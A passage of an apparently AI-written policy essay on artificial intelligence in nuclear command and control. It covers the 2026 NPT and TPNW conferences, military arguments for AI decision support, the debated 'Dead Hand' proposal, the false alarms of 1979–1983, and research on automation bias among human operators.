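### How the NPT conference dropped the language

The supporters' next opportunity came in the spring of 2026, at the four-week review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York. A document agreed there would have carried more weight than 80/23, because the conference works by consensus and all five recognised nuclear powers would have had to accept it.

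The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of a final document. His first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. It also proposed measures against the "entanglement" of conventional and strategic forces and against interference in command and control. The fourth version omitted both passages, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It retained a milder reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

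The public record doesn't support blaming Russia alone, although Russia is an obvious suspect because it has long opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements. The UN account doesn't name which states backed the language or objected to it. Britain, France and the United States had voted against resolution 80/23 months before, and under the consensus rule any member could have pressed the president to delete a sentence. Some non-nuclear states also dislike language that seems to regulate nuclear use instead of forbidding it.

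Another possibility is that the sentence on human control was lost in general trimming. The fourth version was shorter than the first, and the president had cut or weakened much of the disarmament section, including no first use, criticism of new weapons and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Still, someone evidently thought the sentence was expendable. This is odd, because the United States promised a human "in the loop" in its report to the same conference, and Russia described human judgment as decisive in its own.

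The conference then failed over a different issue. Delegates could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme, and Do did not put the document forward for adoption. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome, and the next is not due until 2031. The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to accept the fourth version, so even a successful conference would have produced a text without language on human control. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons.

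### From Chicago to Rome

As diplomatic talks have stalled, some of the pressure for a treaty has come from scientists and the Catholic Church. In July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. Most of it repeated older requests, such as continuing the halt to nuclear testing. It also urged nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control and oversight of nuclear command because of the risks from AI, a policy each government could adopt on its own.

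The Rome Declaration of July 2026 went further and called for a treaty. It came out of the meeting at Castel Gandolfo where Kimball presented the limits on AI in nuclear command. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on church teaching, was the background to that meeting. The church was a natural host because the Holy See was among the first to ratify the TPNW, in 2017, and Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, had condemned even possessing nuclear weapons.

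Laureates and popes can't negotiate for states, but their appeals have sometimes mattered. The manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955 led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control when their governments were barely doing so. But the treaties that followed also needed leaders in Washington and Moscow who wanted an agreement. The Rome Declaration appeared in the same year that those two governments let language on human control be dropped from an NPT text.

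### What a treaty would add

A treaty would outlast the leaders who signed it, at least until a successor formally withdrew. It would also have to define its terms, and states normally negotiate the kind of definitions that Russia says are missing. An agreement that an officer must be able to reject a program's ranking and obtain another, for example, would settle more than any of the pledges have.

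However, legal force doesn't help much if nobody can detect a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. Violations of a treaty on AI in nuclear command would be even harder to detect because of the access problem that Su and colleagues described.

The more basic difficulty is that a treaty binds only the states that join. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a resolution with no legal force, so they are unlikely to accept the same words as law. Supporters could go ahead without them, as the sponsors of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did without the United States, Russia and China. Those sponsors hoped a ban would stigmatize the weapon and eventually influence states outside the treaty. In December 2025 the Assembly still supported that treaty by 159 votes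 to 1, but several of its members reportedly intended to leave. Governments can abandon binding commitments as well as voluntary ones when they feel threatened, although they have to leave a treaty publicly.

The closest thing to an active negotiation concerns autonomous weapons. The Assembly has asked the parties to an existing convention on conventional weapons to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Such an agreement might one day cover a drone that chooses its own target, but it would be a poor fit for a president's briefing because a briefing is not a weapon.

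The rule in paragraph 2, against systems that start a nuclear decision by themselves, would be the easiest to agree on because most of the nuclear powers have already promised something close to it. For the same reason, it would change the least, unless one of them has an automatic trigger.

### The ban treaty and the campaign behind it

Abolitionists reply that the mistake is trying to regulate the weapons at all. Their main organisation is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that grew out of a doctors' movement and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the TPNW. The doctors reasoned that no health service could treat the casualties of a nuclear war, so the only option was to prevent one. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of the doctors' movement, addressed the treaty's first review conference in New York on 3 December 2026 (IPPNW,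 2026).

The TPNW has been in force since January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so. It has no clause on AI, but its ban on the weapons themselves makes one largely unnecessary. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and then destroy them within ten years, the deadline set by the members. Taking the weapons off operational status would end launch on warning and remove most of the time pressure that makes AI attractive in nuclear command. The treaty is a far more complete remedy than a human-control pledge, but no nuclear-armed state has accepted it.

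The members were nevertheless thinking about AI. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. A Mexican diplomat, Braulio Fausto, spoke there about AI in nuclear weapons systems, so Mexico, which led the work on 80/23, was making the same case to abolitionists.

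The conference ended on 4 December with a declaration and nine decisions, adopted by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The members warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that 75 member states, 26 signatories that have not yet ratified and 46 observers attended. None of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

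Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear-test veterans and a wider French compensation law, both from the days around the meeting. The timing suggests a link, and ICAN's long work with test survivors may well have contributed. But both measures deal with past explosions, so they are not evidence that the treaty's members can influence how Britain or France would order a launch.

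### Whether safer weapons are harder to abolish

Abolitionists have reason to be wary of the human-control campaign even when they support its demand. If governments can present their command systems as carefully supervised and free of rogue software, voters may be reassured that humans will decide and worry less about the weapons themselves. Abolitionists want to make it impossible for humans to decide to use nuclear weapons at all. The TPNW declaration rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons deter attack, referring to "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), from Japan's Jiji Press.

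The NPT drafts provide some evidence for the abolitionists' worry. Between the first draft and the fourth, references to the urgency of disarmament disappeared, while the passages on dialogue, crisis communications and risk reduction grew. This may not have been anyone's plan, but nuclear-armed states find risk reduction much easier to accept, and in a negotiation it can take the place of what they don't want to discuss.

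A government can, however, improve its launch safeguards and reduce its arsenal at the same time. In the early 1990s the United States tightened its safeguards against mistaken launch, following the Kirkpatrick commission, and also cut its arsenal deeply. The cuts came mainly from the end of the Cold War, so this example doesn't show that safety work leads to disarmament.

Supporters of risk reduction reply that it can't wait for disarmament, and that their argument doesn't depend on believing in deterrence. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, some are putting new software into the systems around those weapons, and a false alarm could come well before any of these states disarms. The sponsors of 80/23 accepted this reasoning when they wrote "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into three of the four operative paragraphs, and the TPNW's members accepted it when they asked governments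 that had boycotted their conference to keep humans in control.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what campaigners should ask for first and how they should describe it. ICAN can support human control as long as nobody offers it as a reason to keep the weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners need the cooperation of officials who believe in deterrence, and those officials are unlikely to open their safeguards to review for people who call deterrence a fallacy. Even disarmament would need some of the same safeguards, because a state that joined the TPNW could take up to ten years to destroy its warheads, and until then it would have to guard those that remained against theft, accident and unauthorised use.

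## The case for AI in nuclear command without outside rules

The governments that would have to accept these limits and treaties mostly think they don't need them. Their commanders want AI in nuclear command and believe that national policy is enough to ensure that a person makes the launch decision.

General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, argued in an October 2024 speech that the decades-old American command system needed AI to cope with new threats and a flood of sensor data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quotes him as saying that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities", but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Cotton was blunter that November, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*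 (2024), he told his audience that Strategic Command did not have, and never would have, a WOPR, the computer that controls the American arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, testified in March 2026 that AI was already "integral" to the command's work. He also told the House subcommittee that AI, autonomous weapons and new sensors were changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). Correll wants to use "data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

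"Decision advantage" usually means deciding faster or better than an opponent. Cotton used that term, but DevX reports that he also spoke of giving leaders more "decision space", which seems to mean time and room to think. Both sides in a crisis could have more decision space, and both would be safer for it, but only one can have an advantage over the other.

### What commanders expect AI to improve

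The first expected benefit is earlier and more accurate warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in August 2024 Cotton described AI as a tool for analysing large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data.

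Radar shows how this could work. A radar must pick out a weak echo from background noise. Many radars compare the signal from each small patch of sky with the average noise in the neighbouring patches, and raise an alarm if the signal exceeds a set multiple of that average. Engineers choose the multiple to keep the false alarm rate constant. In the simplest textbook version, with 20 neighbouring patches, the signal must be about 20 times the average noise to limit false alarms to one in a million measurements. If the engineers accept one in ten thousand, the threshold falls to about 12 times. The radar can then detect fainter or more distant objects, but it raises a hundred times as many false alarms.

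An algorithm that had learned the patterns in the noise could ease this trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, Air University's digest of US Air Force research, includes a 2025 study by Major Joseph Boben of how AI could improve this technique in air defence. Boben focused on detecting stealthy aircraft, but missile-warning radars have a similar problem.

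Reducing false alarms would help, but most alarms could still be false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a missile attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9 percent would be real. If instead a second, fully independent system with the original error rate had to confirm each alarm, about 99 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real.

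These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare event. The American practice of checking infrared against radar is therefore worth more than a large improvement in either sensor. That advantage would shrink if the same AI software processed the data from both.

Commanders also expect AI to help after the warning. Cotton said that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" so that leaders could respond to "complex, time sensitive scenarios". He didn't describe the tools, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) suggests what they might look like. Companies already use groups of AI agents to analyse large datasets, generate scenarios and make recommendations to executives, and Israel and Ukraine have used AI in intelligence analysis and command. Success in these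 settings is only weak evidence that the tools would work for nuclear commanders, because they can't compare thousands of recommendations with what happened next, as a company or an army in the field can.

A better argument is that AI could make the command system more resilient. Cotton said the system must be secure and redundant enough to work in both conventional and nuclear conflicts (Breaking Defense, 2024). Software can learn a network's normal traffic and flag an intruder who behaves differently. Hruby and Miller rated this use among the best.

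A resilient command system should also strengthen deterrence. An enemy might strike first if it hoped to kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces before they could respond, but it would gain much less if their orders would still get through. Cotton wanted adversaries to know that American nuclear command is ready at all hours and "cannot be compromised". Resilience is probably the strongest part of the military's case, because a president who trusts the system to survive has less reason to launch before the first warhead lands.

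But Cotton also wanted AI for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which could work against this. In another study in the Air University digest, Bergin warns that shared warning and command systems leave leaders much less time to decide and could lead to unintended escalation. Bergin recommends building conventional command systems separate from the nuclear networks. People within the US military therefore disagree about integration, and on this point Bergin is close to the Arms Control Association.

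### Where the saved minutes would go

Cotton's "decision space" depends on the president getting the time that AI saves. Kimball doubts that this will happen, arguing that faster processing enables a "higher operational tempo", which may endanger human oversight of both decisions and plans. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, warned in a UN disarmament debate that without guardrails AI risks "accelerating decision-making beyond human control".

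Once a missile is in flight, the commanders have a fairly good argument that faster assessment would give a president more time to decide. In an ordinary battle both sides can speed up, so an army that saves ten minutes may soon need them just to keep pace, but a missile doesn't fly faster because the defender has better software. If the United States took two minutes less to assess an attack with a 15-minute flight time, a president who had six minutes to decide before the silo-based missiles had to launch might have eight.

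Those minutes could still be lost if officers filled them with a longer briefing or more options, or if an enemy moved its submarines closer to the coast. The military might also use fast software as a reason to remove a human check, as General O'Shaughnessy's 2020 proposal would have done.

Time pressure can also build before any launch. If AI speeds up a conventional war, leaders may reach the nuclear decision after days of events they have barely had time to understand, and two extra minutes to decide wouldn't make up for that.

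No public figures show how long American warning and briefing take with and without AI. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* criticizes the military for relying on "vague buzzwords" without explaining how it plans to use the technology. Strategic Command could answer part of this criticism without an outside rule by adopting a procedure that reserves any time saved by AI for the president, and testing it in exercises.

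### Why the nuclear powers didn't support resolution 80/23

The governments stated their objections to outside rules most clearly when explaining their votes on resolution 80/23, in which the General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all requested recorded votes on the text or parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, covers the subject only briefly. The three governments objected that the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their 2022 promise of human control. The Trump administration had therefore renewed the broad promise more than six months before its report to the NPT conference, so American reluctance is a less likely reason why the resolution credits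 the promise only to Britain and France.

Several governments without nuclear weapons agreed that the text was unbalanced. Australia voted for it but wanted it to say more about AI's opportunities, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript. Japan abstained for a similar reason, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have better reflected how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war.

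Switzerland also abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical limits. Its delegate said the wording seemed to mix general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. The paragraph won 94 votes in the committee, compared with 115 for the whole draft, though fewer delegations voted on the paragraph. The Swiss criticism is fair about direct causes, since people still stand between the software and the weapons, but it doesn't address Shanahan's worry about errors that reach a leader as trusted information.

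Mexico, the lead sponsor, rejected the argument from benefits altogether. According to Reaching Critical Will, it wanted governments to avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI and argued that talk of efficiency only encourages "more efficient militarization". That position is too sweeping, because a radar that raises fewer false alarms makes Mexico safer too. But the Western objection is also weak. Egypt's delegate said the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement, but the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". A paragraph on benefits might have won over Japan, but probably not Washington.

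American votes on the broader subject of military AI support that guess. The United States voted for a resolution in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Klare quotes the delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation objected to international oversight itself, even though the 2025 resolution mainly arranged three days of talks. Mexico had likewise told the committee that its nuclear draft created no new mechanism or process.

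India abstained, for reasons closer to those of the Western powers than to Russia's. Its delegate said that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that AI could have "positive effects in enhancing NC3", and that governments shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology. The delegate also said the subject needed more discussion because states didn't share an understanding of the concepts. India did vote for the general resolution on military AI, abstaining only on two paragraphs because it doesn't accept that human rights law governs armed conflict (India, 2025).

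China is harder to place because it supports outside rules in principle but has avoided several of the proposed texts. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs spoke of the "huge risks" of military AI and called for restraint. In another statement that month, the ministry endorsed "multilateralism" and "cooperative governance". But China abstained on 80/23, and both China and the United States declined to join the declaration at the 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

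### Russia and the undefined terms

Russia gave the most detailed explanation. The day before the vote, its delegate called the draft "clearly premature" because states had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or human control. He said that without one, states could interpret any promise differently. He also thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider balance between the nuclear powers, and wanted the discussion held mainly among states that have the weapons.

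Russia had already made this objection to "meaningful human control" in comments in December 2024. It suggested several ways to exercise control, according to the Arms Control Association, but evidently wanted each state to choose its own.

The objection has some merit. An undefined rule lets a careless government claim to comply and may lead a careful one to give up useful software. The narrow and broad pledges show how much a few words can change what a pledge covers.

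Still, governments usually agree on definitions by negotiating them, and Russia opposed the text that would have encouraged such talks at the UN. Its own national report of May 2026 also relies on undefined terms. As Kimball notes, the report calls Russia's reliance on human judgment "an immutable constant". Russia evidently thinks these words are clear enough to reassure others, though it hasn't strictly contradicted itself, because a national statement isn't an international agreement. The dialogue among China, Russia and the United States announced in Shenzhen is close to the forum Russia asked for, and would be a good test of whether Russia wants definitions or only to avoid commitments.

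Secrecy is a more practical reason to prefer national policy. Outsiders could hardly check the software, so a strict rule might restrain the states that obeyed it without exposing those that broke it. This is a good argument against relying on rules alone, though a weak one against agreeing on what the rules should mean.

### The argument for an American Dead Hand

A small minority wants to go much further than Cotton. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, and that a president might soon have too little time to decide. They proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

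Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that an enemy who expects it has nothing to gain by killing the president first. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, responded within weeks of the first article that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Luke O'Brien also rejected the proposal that September, in a War on the Rocks reply titled *Whither Skynet?*

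The proposal's main weakness is that the system would launch on warning of an attack. Unlike Perimeter in Yarynich's account, a system meant to launch before an incoming missile lands can't wait to detect nuclear explosions, so a convincing false alarm could start a war with nobody able to stop it.

It isn't clear that the United States needs such a system either. Its submarines would probably survive a surprise attack, but an enemy might destroy the ability to send them an order. More durable communications and a clear line of succession would address that without letting software decide to launch. Cotton's promise never to let AI make the decision and the policy Congress adopted in 2024 both rule out the proposal, so campaigners shouldn't treat it as the American military's position.

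### Scholars who expect AI to stabilise deterrence

Some scholars doubt that AI will make nuclear war more likely. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help a defender at least as much as an attacker. Many people fear that AI will help an attacker find mobile launchers and submarines, but a defender could also use it to create decoys and false signals that confuse the attacker's sensors. The attacker could then never be sure of destroying every weapon.

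In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubt that AI will bring a sudden breakthrough against nuclear forces. An attacker would need to find and destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at almost the same moment, because even a few surviving missiles could kill millions. Better sensors improve the attacker's odds, but its leader would have to trust an untested system with the country's survival.

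These arguments are plausible, but only a war could test them, and they depend on what leaders believe and on what the technology can do. A government that wrongly thinks its launchers are exposed may still put them on higher alert. Deception also adds risk in a crisis, because an enemy that can't trust its sensors may mistake a harmless movement for preparation for an attack.

If Geist is right, the most stabilising uses of AI are those that help forces and communications survive. A government confident it could retaliate the next day would have much less need for software that saves two minutes.

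## Whether people who rely on AI still control the decision

Commanders and campaigners agree that a person should make the launch decision. They disagree about how much control this gives the person when most of what they know comes from software. No experiment can reproduce a real nuclear crisis, but American and Soviet officers have several times seen an attack on their screens when none was under way. Those cases are probably the best evidence of how people in nuclear command respond when a machine is wrong.

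### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet missile attack appeared at the same time on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and the silo-based missiles. Ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

The attack came from a simulation. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that story a distortion and says that software for testing the computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display,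 and that NORAD could never reproduce the failure exactly. Nothing on the screens revealed the error, as the title of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests. Officers recognised the error because the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD's officers had no display showing them what they were sending.

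At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines anyway, because standing instructions required it at any sign of attack.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what followed. NORAD reported all clear at 2:28. At 2:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's showed 200 from submarines. At one point a display listed 220 missiles that had already landed. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer brought more senior commanders into the discussion, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

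Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it again showed missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines again. SAC took 17 minutes to stand down, although officers already knew the system could produce false warnings.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. According to a story passed on by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then phoned again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

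The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. Kimball may be right, because the Archive elsewhere says the November screens showed 1,400 missiles, and the figure of 2,200 looks more like an error from the chip that was inserting twos in June 1980. The figure of 250 fits neither date.

### What let the officers doubt the screen

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms and concluded that people had corrected the machine's mistake. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they report that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and some of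 the radars sent data directly to each post, separately from NORAD's processed version.

Podvig draws nearly the opposite lesson. Officers had sensor data showing no attack, yet they kept reacting to random numbers on a screen. In Podvig's view, they had no good reason to call even the first conference, let alone the more senior one. Their checklists lacked an option such as "I don't trust this thing", and nobody felt able to improvise one.

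Both readings fit the facts. Nobody came close to launching a missile, and a crew that has started a bomber's engines can easily shut them down. But the June errors were unusually easy to spot. If AI misread the data in a warning system, the result would probably be a coherent attack that looked the same at every post, as in the 1979 simulation. That would leave only one of the three reasons for doubt, the separate sensor data, and only if the same software hadn't processed that too.

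The officers were also lucky in their timing. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have confirmed that missiles were in flight. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive cites, argues that a Soviet test or a political crisis at the wrong moment could have made officials much more nervous. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It also found that the false events had not stopped.

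### Petrov in 1983

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension with NATO. Satellites reported five American missiles to a bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the error to light reflected from clouds, which the system mistook for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in command, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

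Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected any missiles until some minutes later, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first. Petrov relied mainly on his assumption about how a war would begin and on what he knew about the satellite system.

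Petrov knew far more about the Soviet missile warning system than most operators would. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system, which had entered service in 1982 before it was fully ready. An officer who works with a large neural network can't understand it in the same way. Petrov also doubted the alarm mainly because it showed too few missiles for a real first strike, so if the software had reported 500, the same reasoning would have led him to believe it.

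Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say Petrov saved the world single-handedly. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) point out in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that the computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically. Several levels of command stood between the bunker and any launch order, and Soviet plans probably called for waiting until warheads had exploded before launching. The case therefore supports a slower launch posture at least as much as it supports human judgement.

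### What experiments and the Patriot shootdowns add

These alarms are few, and they all ended well. Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

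Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting when they know a little about AI, but more careful when they know a lot.

The 23 percent understates how far people deferred, because participants had a reason to switch only when the advice contradicted them. With two possible answers, random advice does that about half the time, so participants probably gave way in nearly half of all disagreements. Often this was sensible, because they had identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly when practicing, little better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to right and wrong answers together, so their figures measure reliance on advice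 and only indirectly measure automation bias.

The task is closer to a junior warning officer's work than to a president's. The participants were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. The shape of their curve may hold in a nuclear crisis, but the percentages probably don't.

In Iraq in 2003, trained soldiers using the Patriot, an American air-defence system, misidentified and fired on allied aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) blame the way the Army used the system. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and crews had learned to trust Patriot from its success in the 1991 Gulf War. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a mode that required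 a person's approval, which meets the usual definition of a human in the loop, and a person approved the shot at a wrongly identified target.

The Navy had taken the opposite approach with Aegis, a very similar system, and trained its crews to rely on their own judgement. In 1988, while fighting Iranian ships, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, so more trust in the system would have helped in this case.

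Nuclear officers would have far more reason to hesitate than a Patriot crew, because their mistake could start a nuclear war and a Patriot crew may have only seconds to save itself. But the situations are otherwise uncomfortably similar, since both crews work quickly from a screen and have trained for an enemy who might attack at any minute.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that this kind of over-reliance is a greater risk than autonomy itself. Saltini warned in 2025 that both too little and too much trust in software can distort a decision, even when it works properly. If leaders trust software mainly when it agrees with them, as the experts in Saltini's workshops did, the software will be a poor check on a president who already expects an attack.

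Horowitz (2026) is more hopeful, and suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. That seems likely for tools that people use every day and whose failures they can see. But officers who watch for nuclear attacks will get much less practice with the errors that matter most.

### How deference weakens the check

An officer who defers to a warning system can let through many errors that independent checking would catch. In a hypothetical example, the system gets 1 percent of its cases wrong, so 100,000 cases produce 1,000 errors. An officer who checks every case independently catches 90 percent of the errors, which leaves 100, or 0.1 percent of cases. But if the officer gets used to the system being right and accepts its answer without checking in 80 percent of cases, the 800 errors in those cases all get through. The officer checks the cases containing the other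 200 errors and misses 20, so 820 errors remain, or 0.82 percent of cases.

| Machine's error rate | What the officer does | Errors left in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Checks every case and catches 90% of errors | 100 |
| 1% | Defers in 80% of cases, catches 90% of errors in the rest | 820 |
| 1% | Defers in 80% of cases, catches every error in the rest | 800 |
| 1% | Defers in 40% of cases, catches 90% of errors in the rest | 460 |
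| 0.2% | Always defers | 200 |

Making the officer a perfect checker hardly helps, while halving the officer's deference removes almost half of the errors. The last row bears on the commanders' case for better software, because it shows that a machine five times as accurate, with an officer who always defers, still lets through twice as many errors as the original machine with a careful officer. A machine more than ten times as accurate would let through fewer errors than that pair, but the safety would then come entirely from the machine, and the promise of human control would add nothing. The example leaves out cases in which an officer rejects a correct result, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

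A nuclear crisis would push people to defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn regard it as well established that people rely more on automation when they are short of time. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, NORAD reached an assessment within about three minutes, but the command posts took half an hour to resolve the matter, roughly as long as a missile takes to arrive from Russia. A president with six minutes to decide could not have waited that long.

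A choice of response is harder to check than a warning of attack. In 1980 an officer could phone NORAD and ask what the satellites had seen, but no sensor can show that a limited strike would provoke a larger one. People also tend to anchor, judging later options against the first one they see. A president with a ranked list may compare every option with the one at the top and never ask what the list leaves out. This is the danger in the menus "devised by algorithms" that Kimball describes. Presidents already choose from menus their staff prepare, so anchoring isn't new, but they can ask a general why an option comes first.

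AI could also gradually remove the separate sources of information that officers relied on in 1979 and 1980. A single combined display is easier to read than several raw feeds, and if it is almost always right, a command may stop paying people to watch the feeds. The people who remain may lose the skill to interpret the feeds. Kahn and colleagues describe the same concern about airline pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009. The crew stalled the plane after its autopilot shut off, without recognising what was happening.

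### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is an obvious remedy with a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for the people who use such systems. In the nine-country survey, people with the most background in AI deferred least, but the researchers didn't train anyone in AI, so this is only a correlation. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the researchers had few real experts to study. Deference peaked among people with moderate knowledge, which is a reason to be wary of short courses. Rote drills made Patriot crews trust their system more, and the Navy shot down the airliner despite its emphasis on human judgement.

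A display could instead show how confident the software is in its answer. Horowitz and Kahn tested a related idea. They told some participants that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still going on. The first description raised the switching rate for AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points, although the researchers had set at random whether the advice was right. A confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the software is correct, and engineers have no real missile attacks to check it against. People may also ignore what a display shows. Before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

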